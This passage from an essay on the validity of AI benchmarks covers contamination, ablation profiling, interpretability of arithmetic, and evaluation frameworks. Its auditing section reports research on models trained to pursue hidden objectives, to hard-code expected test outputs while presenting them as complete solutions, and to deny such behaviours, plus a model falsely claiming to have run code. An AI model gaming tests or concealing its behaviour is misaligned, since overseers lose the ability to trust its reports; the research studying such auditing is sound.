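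This proves that the models had seen those items, but it doesn't show how much that helped them, since a model may have memorised an answer it could easily have worked out. The effect is clearer on items that are nearly impossible without inside knowledge, 31 of which GPT-5.2 solved. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentions the later software release that introduced it. Contamination and faulty items therefore interact, since a faulty test lowers a model's score less if the model remembers what the test requires.

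Another way to detect memorisation is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it exactly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this test to three 2026 models and found that they guessed the missing option far less often on newly written questions than on three existing benchmarks. But they sometimes guessed it on the new questions too, perhaps because the other options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove that a model has seen the question.

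To measure how much prior exposure to test items affects a score, researchers give the model items it can't have seen. They write new items by the same procedure as the originals, or change details of the old ones, such as the names and numbers in a word problem. Two well-known early studies from 2024 used grade-school mathematics. Researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems to match an existing set and found that some models did clearly worse on them, while the strongest did about as well as before. Researchers at Apple found that changing the names and numbers in old problems lowered scores somewhat, and that adding irrelevant remarks lowered them a great deal.

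The same method still produces large drops in current models' scores. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, slightly alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two Chinese models scored lower on the altered tasks than on the originals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

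The paper suggests that the models have overfitted to the benchmark, which is plausible, but the altered tasks may simply be harder. A model whose training ended before the old tasks were public could serve as a control. If the control drops 6 points on the new tasks and a suspect model drops 15, the new tasks are probably harder by about 6 points, and exposure to the old tasks accounts for about 9. This estimate is rough because the control will usually be an older and weaker model, and 6 points near the bottom of the scale may not correspond to 6 near the top.

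Holding some problems back from the start avoids rewriting them, but the shared and held-out problems still have to be equally hard. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the shared problems and 50% of the held-out ones. If access had helped a lot, we would expect a higher score on the shared problems. The held-out problems may have been easier, though, so access could still have given the model a small advantage.

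### Dividing up a gap

Suppose a company advertises that model A scores 70% on a benchmark and its rival, model B, only 60%. A ran in a harness that preserves its reasoning, with a time limit of four hours per task. B ran in a basic harness with a limit of one hour. A tester wants to know how much of the 10-point gap is due to each of these differences, so she runs B under all four combinations:

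| Model B | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Basic harness | 60% | 61% |
| Better harness | 62% | 68% |

The better harness alone adds 2 points and the longer limit alone adds 1, but together they add 8. The extra amount is the interaction between them:

$$68 - 62 - 61 + 60 = 5.$$

This could easily happen. B forgets little in a one-hour run, so a better memory hardly helps. In a four-hour run with the basic harness, B spends the extra time rediscovering what it has forgotten.

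The harness's share of the 8 points depends on which change the tester makes first. If she changes the harness first, that adds 2 points and changing the time limit adds the other 6. If she changes the time limit first, that adds 1 point and changing the harness adds the other 7. She could average over the two orders, which attributes 4.5 points to the harness and 3.5 to the time limit. These shares add up to 8 only because the method is designed to make them do so. Someone who improved only the harness would gain 2 points, not 4.5.

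The seconds in a simple program's profile add up without any such convention, but the 5 extra points here can't be attributed to either factor alone, because B gains them only when both change.

The remaining gap also depends on the test conditions. With the better harness and four hours, A leads by 2 points, 70% to 68%. Suppose that with the basic harness and one hour, A leads by 5 points, 65% to 60%. Both comparisons are fair because the two models are tested under the same conditions each time. A's lead is larger under the poorer conditions because they lower its score less than B's. The tester therefore needs to report the conditions along with the size of A's lead.

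Testing every combination of settings soon becomes expensive. Five factors with two settings each require 32 runs. ARC Prize's cheapest run of Astra cost $17,332, so 32 runs at that price would cost about $555,000. Engineers can afford thousands of runs of a small program, but AI testers usually have to vary a few factors and hope that these don't interact much with the rest.

Suppose the tester has enough money to run both models in the better harness with four hours and ample memory. She also drops the broken items, replaces any that either model may have seen, and has people check the marking. A still leads by 2 points, and she repeats the runs until chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The causes she has removed can't explain the lead, but A may be better at planning, know these particular software libraries better, or check its work more often before submitting it. Each of these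 would produce the same 2-point lead here, but they imply different results on a project with unfamiliar libraries. To separate them, she would have to vary the items, which requires some idea of which features of an item call for planning and which for knowledge, as Embretson had for her matrix puzzles.

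## Looking inside the model for what produces the answers

So far, the tester with the unexplained 2-point lead has studied both models only from the outside. If she has their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, she can also look inside. Altered problems can expose some shortcuts well before they fail in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, therefore goes too far when it argues that only a look inside can show, before such a failure, whether a model learned the right method or a shortcut. But altered problems expose only the shortcuts somebody thought to test for, whereas a profiler lists every function that takes up time, including ones the engineer never suspected.

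### Profiling a benchmark

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to produce such a list for benchmark scores. They chose ten abilities from research on human intelligence, including quantitative reasoning, deductive reasoning and long-term knowledge. For each ability, OpenAI's model o4-mini wrote 2,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. A question about analogies might ask what is to a bee as a nest is to a bird, with "honey" and "wasp" among the wrong answers so that a loose association with bees isn't enough to find the right one.

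The researchers then estimated how much each parameter matters for each ability:

$$I_j = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\cdot\theta_j\right|$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the parameter and $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on that ability's questions. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the parameter. Multiplying it by the parameter's value gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the parameter were set to zero. This treats the rate as constant as the parameter goes to zero, and it considers only one parameter at a time.

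They ranked the parameters in the model's feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers), which process each piece of text separately, and set the top 1.024% to zero. They left alone the attention layers, which move information between pieces of text. Such an intervention is an ablation, because it disables part of the model to see what is lost. The ten damaged copies of the model, one per ability, then took ordinary benchmarks. The loss on each benchmark is the Ability Impact Score:

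$$\text{AIS} = \frac{\text{baseline} - \text{ablated}}{\text{baseline} - \text{chance}}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a four-option test, where guessing would score 0.25, and an ablated copy scores 0.58. The impact score is (0.80 − 0.58)/(0.80 − 0.25) = 0.40, so the ablation removed 40% of the model's score above guessing.

The table gives some of the published scores for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with the sums added. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, LogiQA contains logic puzzles, and HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming tasks.

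| Ability removed | GSM8K | LogiQA | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.266 | 0.109 |
| Semantic relations | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.328 | 0.122 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.112 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.243 | 0.122 |
| Sum over all ten abilities | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.93 | 1.13 |

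GSM8K depended more on knowledge and on understanding how things in a text relate than on quantitative reasoning, which tied for sixth among the ten abilities. LogiQA depended more on temporal reasoning than on deduction. Kim and colleagues conclude that a label such as "math" or "logic" doesn't adequately describe what a benchmark measures.

They also reported that removing some abilities improved LogiQA scores by 1 to 2 percentage points, and suggest that outside knowledge makes the model more likely to choose plausible wrong options. But on a test with four options, an impact score of −0.010 corresponds to at most about 0.75 points, so the improvement may well be noise.

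Kim and colleagues checked their method in two ways. First, ten volunteers with university degrees looked at a sample of the questions and picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time, ranging from 74% to 100% across abilities. Second, the researchers compared ablating only feed-forward layers with ablating all layers. Removing the parameters for quantitative reasoning from the feed-forward layers lowered the GSM8K score from 77.3% to 74.2%, while removing the top 1.024% across all layers lowered it to 9.0%. After the milder ablation, the model still wrote fluently but made mistakes. When asked how long a woman walks in five days if she works 8 hours a day and walks 5 minutes in each hour, one ablated copy counted 5 minutes of walking for every minute of work and answered 12,000 minutes instead of 200.

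Those accuracies don't match the published impact scores. By the paper's formula, a fall from 77.3% to 74.2% gives a score of 0.040, but the table lists 0.060. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, removing the ability to recall details from a passage cut accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives 0.33 for that drop, but the published score is 0.09. On GSM8K, the two scores that can be checked are both about 1.5 times too high, so the order of the abilities there may still be right, but comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable.

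The method also gave somewhat different profiles for the three models tested, with an average similarity of 0.64 on an index where 1 means identical. Kim and colleagues call this broadly consistent, but the same formula gives a higher similarity, 0.69, between a profile spread equally across all ten abilities and one spread equally across only five of them.

### What an ablation removes

The volunteers could judge only what a question appears to require. Nobody has examined the processes that produce the answers to these questions, which Embretson calls construct representation. If the quantitative questions mostly test careful reading, the parameters that rank highest for them will be the ones for careful reading. Kim and colleagues wanted to find out whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are labelled as measuring, but their method relies on ten new tests whose labels could be wrong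 in the same way.

An ablation may also damage parts that many abilities share, so a lower score doesn't show that the ablated part produces the ability being tested. On MBPP, each of the ten ablations lowered the score by 9% to 13%. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that programming requires a broad range of skills, but we would expect the same result if each ablation made the model slightly worse at everything.

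Two comparisons would help, and the paper's two checks include neither. The first is to zero the same number of feed-forward parameters chosen at random, and the second is to give each damaged copy all ten sets of questions. Removing quantitative reasoning should lower scores on the quantitative questions far more than on the analogies, and removing analogical reasoning should do the opposite.

The GSM8K finding is therefore hard to interpret. It might be correct, since word problems require reading and everyday knowledge. But the gap between 0.091 and 0.060 is only about 2 points of accuracy, and when a result is this unexpected, we should check the method that produced it before revising our view of what GSM8K measures.

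### How a model adds

A mechanism is easier to look for in arithmetic, because everybody agrees on the right answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models were small or medium-sized even by the standards of the time, and they had to answer immediately, without writing out any working.

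The researchers recorded a model's internal activity on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They then gave the model another, "226 − 68 =", and replaced one component's activity with that component's recorded activity from the first problem. If this makes the model more likely to answer 38 and less likely to answer 158, that component matters for arithmetic. Most of the feed-forward layers and a few parts of the attention layers mattered. Researchers call such a set of connected components a circuit.

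To test how much the circuit explains, the researchers held everything outside it at its average activity and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct answer. On a scale where 0 is a model with every component held at its average and 1 is the intact model, the circuit scored 0.96. This suggests a nearly complete explanation for problems the model had answered correctly, which were the only ones used in the measurement.

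They then examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a feed-forward layer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the behaviour. One such neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the chance of every answer in that range. Another responds when the first number is even. Many small effects like these add up to make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because the model combines many narrow rules instead of using a general method for subtraction or storing each answer separately. They matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns like these.

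To test the account, they disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On problems where that heuristic should apply, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It usually fell less on other problems, as the account predicts.

The account was much worse at explaining errors. The researchers thought the model might fail when too few heuristics apply to a problem, but on average more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. They then measured how strongly the heuristic neurons together favoured the correct answer, and found that they favoured it slightly less on 50 problems the model got wrong than on 50 it got right. This result is weak and close to restating the error, since a model answers wrongly when it favours another number more. It would hardly help predict which new sums the model will get wrong.

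*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does addition. The researchers built a stand-in for the model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can often label because the texts that trigger it have something in common. For 36 + 59, they found two paths through the model. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, rather than these two paths.

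The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also became active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model changed the year to 1998. They had correctly predicted this change, even though the text doesn't mention addition, which is good evidence that the label describes what the feature does.

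Lindsey and colleagues estimate that such tracing gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their published examples are cases where it worked, and even those capture only a small fraction of what happens inside the model. The stand-in model they trace doesn't match the real one exactly, so they add correction terms that nobody can interpret.

The two paths suggest what the model's errors should look like, though they don't by themselves show which new sums it will get wrong. If the rough estimate is less reliable than the last digit, wrong answers to 36 + 59 should more often be 85 or 105 than 94 or 96. Anyone with access to the model could check this by counting both kinds of error over a few thousand sums. If wrong last digits were just as common, either the account would be incomplete or both paths would be equally prone to error.

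### Internal evidence about benchmarks

By 2026 some researchers were using features to study benchmarks themselves, on models several times larger than Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders for seven of the team's own models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network trained to rewrite a model's activity at one layer as a short list of features, in this case 50 or 100 chosen from a vocabulary of at least 32,000.

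To describe a benchmark, the team runs each item through the model and notes which features are active at the end of the question. The features active across all the items make up the benchmark's footprint. If two benchmarks have nearly the same footprint, they probably test much the same thing. If a few items already cover most of a benchmark's footprint, the rest are largely repetition. The team's example of overlap is a pair of mathematics problems from different benchmarks, one about the percentage of spools of thread that are blue and the other about the percentage of socks that are red. The method takes little computation because a single model processes each item only once.

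However, a footprint shows how a model represents a question, not how it gets the answer. A feature for percentages may be active both in a model that computes them correctly and in one that doesn't. To find out whether the feature contributes to correct answers, researchers have to change it.

The team did this for a different fault, in which a model given an English prompt had started to mix Chinese into its reply. They found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got a reply entirely in English. An engineer diagnoses a fault in much the same way, by noticing a symptom, finding a part that might be responsible, and changing it to see whether the symptom goes away. But this is a single example, and the fault may start elsewhere and only show up in this feature. Suppressing the feature doesn't explain why an English prompt activated it.

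### Planting a cause in a model

Engineers test profilers by planting delays in a program. AI researchers can similarly plant a mechanism in a model and see whether their methods find it. Tracr turns a short, human-readable program into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so every step is known in advance. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that a method that works on these artificial networks may not work on naturally trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow this gap by training networks to contain a known circuit, which makes them more realistic than Tracr's. They then used these networks to score circuit-finding methods.

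Other researchers plant a behaviour in a model and test whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. They challenged four teams to discover the objective, and three succeeded. Such a contest is hard to repeat because the teams then know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger suite and replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. The suite has 56 models, made by combining 14 planted behaviours with four training recipes. In the behaviour most directly relevant to coding benchmarks, the model responds to an impossible programming problem by writing code that just outputs the expected test answers, and presents this as a complete solution. The researchers also trained all the models not to admit to their behaviours.

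The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. The tool had a second AI write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

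Tools that use the model's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. The investigator sometimes failed to use evidence it already had. For the model that fakes its test results, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

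These results are evidence against current internal tools, though weaker evidence than the averages suggest. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that the tools' raw output is too long and noisy for such an agent to use directly, so a better investigator might get more out of them. But training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave unusually clear traces, which would make the planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones.

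Missing a planted behaviour also counts fairly against a tool only if the model has that behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested their own method on seven AuditBench models, chosen by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original model.

The method trains a small share of a model's adjustable parameters, such as 5%, on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards that behaviour should learn it faster. In five pairs of models, where only one model in each pair had a planted behaviour, ten kinds of prompting trick failed to distinguish the two, but this limited training succeeded in every pair. It also distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the original.

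Kane and colleagues also tried their method on behaviours nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from the Qwen Team, sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, false claims about running code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, and the other two behaviours reached 0%. This test is more persuasive than another with planted behaviours would be, but a tester still has to suspect a behaviour before checking for it.

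AuditBench tests whether an investigator can name a behaviour that researchers trained into a model, but the researchers don't know which parts of the network carry it out. *Benchmark Profiling* needs a test closer to planted delays. Researchers could teach a model an invented system of units of measurement, then write one benchmark that depends on it and nine that don't. A method that can tell abilities apart should attribute a large share of the score on the first benchmark to the invented system, and almost none on the others.

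### The conditions for profiling, applied to networks

Profiling works well for ordinary programs because running times add up, people designed and named the parts, changes are easy to make and undo, and engineers have a model of the hardware that predicts the result. Neural networks meet some of these conditions much better than others.

Impact scores don't add up the way running times do. On HumanEval, the scores for the ten abilities add up to 1.93, as if the model had lost nearly twice what it had. On LogiQA, they add up to 0.13, which leaves most of the score unassigned. The output of a feed-forward layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions, but whether an answer is right depends on which option ends up with the most support. Removing a neuron that favours 158 makes the answer wrong if 158 leads narrowly, but doesn't change the answer if it leads by a wide margin.

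People choose the number of layers in a network and how they connect, but training determines what each neuron does, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. People or other models then label features by looking at what triggers them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports using internal evidence to evaluate models, but lists three ways in which current features fall short of parts an engineer could debug. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change works on some inputs and fails on similar ones, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour.

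Labels can also be wrong in a way that the original data can't reveal. Lee and colleagues imagine texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and only new texts can show which. They also cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat conversations but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Function names in a program can mislead too, but an engineer can read the code to check.

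Ease of intervention is the condition that networks meet best. Anyone with the parameters can set any of them to zero, run the model and restore the old value exactly. Kim and colleagues ranked the parameters for an ability in about 25 minutes on eight graphics processors. But changing only one thing is difficult, because a parameter may serve many purposes, and setting it to zero can put the rest of the network into a state that never normally occurs. Most outsiders also can't intervene on the leading commercial models, because the companies keep the parameters private.

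Tracing is even harder when the output is long. Each of Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams explains a single step of output, such as the choice of "95". A model fixing a fault in a software project may write tens of thousands of words and commands. Tracing every step would produce a huge number of diagrams, and someone would still have to work out which of them mattered.

The main thing missing for networks is a model that predicts the result. With the roofline model, an engineer can tell when a program runs far slower than it could. No comparable calculation shows that a network with given parameters should score 80% on a benchmark, so an engineer can't tell from a score of 70% that something is wrong inside. Secrecy is the obstacle with Intel's processor, but a researcher with a network's parameters can see every number and every multiplication and still can't predict the score without running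 the test.

### When the mechanism is too detailed

Some would say that the inside of a model is the wrong place to look for an explanation of a capability. A complete, accurate record of a computer's transistors as it sorts a list wouldn't explain the sorting program. If the program compares each item with every other item, doubling the list makes it take about four times as long. That is easy to work out from the method but nearly impossible to see in billions of transistor states. The explanation would also hold on another chip, where the record would be different. By the what-if test, the short description of the method explains more than the record, because it covers more changes.

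Two language models might subtract equally well using different neurons. Someone who wants to know how models in general handle longer numbers may therefore learn more from a theory of the task than from a map of the neurons either one uses.

But lower levels matter when the higher-level account fails. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. The errors came from a few missing entries in a table that the chip used to look up intermediate results, so the mathematics of division could not explain them. Many benchmark errors may likewise have causes that no description of the ability being tested would include.

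The objection also applies more to a list of neurons than to the best work on mechanisms. "One path estimates the size of the sum, and another finds its last digit" already describes a method. This description omits nearly all the detail, yet it predicted what would happen when researchers swapped a feature.

An account this short may not exist for most of what models do. A sorting program has one because somebody thought of the method before writing the code, but training a network doesn't start from a method. The most accurate description of how a model subtracts may be thousands of small rules that together usually produce the right number. In that case, the quickest way to find out where it fails is to test it on subtraction problems.

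## What validity evidence for an AI evaluation would consist of

Testing a model on subtraction problems shows how well it subtracts, as long as the problems are typical and someone marks the answers correctly. Most claims based on benchmarks go beyond the kind of task tested, and the papers that introduce the benchmarks often give little evidence for those claims.

### What benchmark papers report

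In an Oxford Internet Institute review, Andrew Bean and colleagues counted how often 445 benchmark papers give such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in six leading conference series. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers, and then used a language model to narrow these to 522. From these, 29 experts picked the 445 that tested language models on a new or substantially changed benchmark.

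The experts answered a set of questions about each paper and found that 78.2% of the papers define what the benchmark measures. They judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely accepted definition. They found some evidence of validity in 53.4% of the papers, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks.

These shares are rough. Two experts each read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on an index where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 53.4% also includes papers that only suggest their design captures users' needs better, so the share with good evidence is presumably lower. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

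Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the property they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, discuss the limits of any reused data, check for contamination, use statistics, analyse the models' errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Their example of unrepresentative items is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on it wouldn't predict how a model does with large numbers. They consider GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, generally valid for grade-school mathematics. But its designers attribute the difficulty to both reading and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues want to know how much each contributes before anyone treats GSM8K as a test of reasoning.

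### How much evidence a claim needs

The same score can support one claim and not another. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) therefore start with the claim. They first ask whether it is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a certain kind of exam, or a construct, such as reasoning. They then ask how much that differs from what the benchmark measured.

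Their main example is GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer who claims only that her model answers such questions well has to show that the items cover the three subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings where she wants to apply it. If she claims that the model would also do well in doctoral exams, she needs evidence that GPQA scores predict exam results. Salaudeen and colleagues found none in the paper that introduced GPQA. If she claims that the model is good at reasoning, she has to show that the scores agree with other measures of reasoning and don't just reflect knowledge or memory. For that she needs what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, an account of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to things people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues consider this a missing piece in AI evaluation.

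Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start from the concept instead. They compare evaluating AI to measuring democracy or ideology, terms whose meanings people dispute. They argue that before writing any items, designers should narrow the broad idea to an explicit definition that connects it to things they can observe. They complain that AI researchers usually skip this step. For example, scores on two benchmarks might both be reported as "mathematical reasoning", even though one was designed with problem-solving in mind and the other, FrontierMath, with AI's potential contributions to research in mind.

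An explicit definition also lets people who could never check the scoring code raise objections. In a project by Wallach and colleagues on measuring text that demeans social groups, the definition had left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". People with disabilities are more likely than engineers to notice this omission.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the step from score to claim as a logical argument:

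$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of assumptions, and $I$ is the claim someone wants to infer. The researcher writes down the assumptions, looks for evidence for and against each, and then weakens the claim until the evidence supports it. One of the paper's examples is WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasting. A machine-learning model called GraphCast beat the established physical model on several of its measures. To infer that an energy company should switch to GraphCast, we would have to assume that those measures reflect what the company needs. But energy planners need to know how uncertain a forecast is, which GraphCast doesn't provide.

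These researchers disagree about where to begin. Wallach and colleagues work from the concept to the test. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow starting from an existing, flawed benchmark and looking for narrower claims that it can support. They accept that a test may be good enough if it reliably predicts exam results, even if nobody can define what it measures. For claims about something directly measurable, this seems right and takes much less work. For claims about reasoning, the disagreement mostly disappears, because Salaudeen and colleagues then want even more theory than Wallach and colleagues do.

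Freiesleben and Zezulka are more doubtful about claims of general capability. They think benchmarks work best for specific, well-defined problems. The more complex the construct, the more easily a test leaves out part of it or measures something unrelated.

### One claim and five kinds of evidence

Suppose a company claims that its model "can resolve ordinary issues in an unfamiliar codebase without help". An issue is a written bug report or change request, and a codebase is all of a project's code. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for describing what an evaluation measures, as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Here the concept is resolving an issue, each instance is one attempt at one issue, and the amount is the share of attempts that resolve the issue.

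The population takes more work to define. "Ordinary" might cover any issue that a project's developers closed last year with less than a day's work. "Unfamiliar" might mean that the model's training data included none of the project's code. "Without help" might mean that nobody steps in after the model starts, and "resolve" might mean that a maintainer would accept the patch. The company also has to commit to a success rate, say 60%, since a model that resolves 5% of issues can in some sense resolve issues.

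With these definitions, the claim is about something people can measure, so by Salaudeen and colleagues' rules the company doesn't need a theory of software engineering, but it does need validity evidence. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, describe five sources of such evidence: the test's content, the processes behind the answers, the internal structure of the results, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

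According to *Validation of educational assessments*, typical evidence about content includes expert panels and a test blueprint, which is a plan of how much of the test each topic gets. To check the company's claim, researchers could pick 50 projects at random, sort a year's closed issues by type and size, and compare this mix with the benchmark's. If a quarter of ordinary issues require asking the reporter what she meant, and the benchmark contains none of these, its score can't support the claim as worded. SWE-bench Verified uses real issues, but they come from only 12 popular Python projects, and nearly half come from Django. A model trained on public code has probably seen all 12. Audits have also found many faulty items.

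**Response processes.** A correct patch supports the claim only if the model produced it in a way that would also work on a new issue. Testers can read the record of the model's commands, then check their interpretation by, for example, renaming the project's files and functions, deleting its later history, or cutting off web access. If the success rate drops sharply, the model was relying on something that an unfamiliar project might not provide. Claude Opus 4.8's score dropped when Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted web access, which counts somewhat against the claim. A model's own account of how it found a fix is weaker evidence, and researchers can't yet trace a model's internal computation through a task this long.

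**Internal structure.** The company reports the model's success as a single percentage, which makes sense only if the success rate doesn't vary too much between kinds of issue. To check this, researchers would run many models several times on every item and compare the results by project, programming language and type of issue. Suppose a model resolves 85% of issues in famous projects and 35% in obscure ones. It would score 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both, which meets the company's target, but the company's claim is about issues in obscure projects.

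Differences between projects also make the score less certain than it looks. With 500 independent items and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. But if success rates vary between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the items come from 12 projects of equal size, the margin is at least 8 points, however many items the benchmark takes from each project. Researchers could calculate this margin from results they already have, but Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark papers report no uncertainty.

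**Relations to other variables.** The most persuasive evidence would be a comparison with an outside criterion. The company could have its model attempt 100 issues from private codebases, mix its patches with human ones, and ask the maintainers to review them without knowing which are which. If the maintainers accept far fewer than 60% of the model's patches, even after a correction for the human patches they reject, the claim is false. METR's maintainer study had nearly this design and found that passing the tests often isn't enough for a patch to be accepted. But it covered projects from the benchmark, and nobody seems to have done the same for unfamiliar code.

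Some relations should also be absent. If models that write longer patches score higher regardless of quality, the benchmark partly measures length.

**Consequences.** Managers who believe the claim may let the model make small fixes without review. A firm with 40 teams could allow this in 20 of them, chosen at random, and count the later faults and hours of repair work in both groups. Extra faults would count against the claim if they came from something the benchmark should have tested, such as whether other people can maintain the new code, but not if they arose because managers gave the model work that the claim never covered. There is very little evidence of this kind. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding by Meimandi and colleagues that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them, because of which aspects of performance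 the evaluations measure.

### Two trials with people

Researchers can test a productivity claim directly by comparing people's work with and without the tool. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. According to the writer Philipp Dubach, tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. The confidence interval for the increase in time was 2% to 39%.

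The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from early 2025 or before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon of any model in METR's paper that year, and few readers of that paper would have predicted a slowdown. The trial is evidence against inferring from a model's success on coding tests that it will save experts time. It doesn't show that the model couldn't resolve issues on its own, because a developer who knows a project well may need longer to explain a task and check the patch than to write the patch herself.

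*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports on a follow-up that METR started in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. For ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Others kept certain tasks out of the study. AI probably speeds up these developers and tasks the most, so the true speedup is probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who joined, and it couldn't measure time properly when developers ran several AI agents at once. It thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it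 did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

Surveying people is easier than running a trial, but less trustworthy. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

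Language models do well on written biology tests, which raised the worry that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. In a second trial, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one with access to language models and the other with only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to building a virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

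Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Three more finishers in the first group would have raised its share to 9.1%. That group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial shows that a model with a high score on written questions doesn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The models were from mid-2025, and the result may not hold for later ones.

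### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

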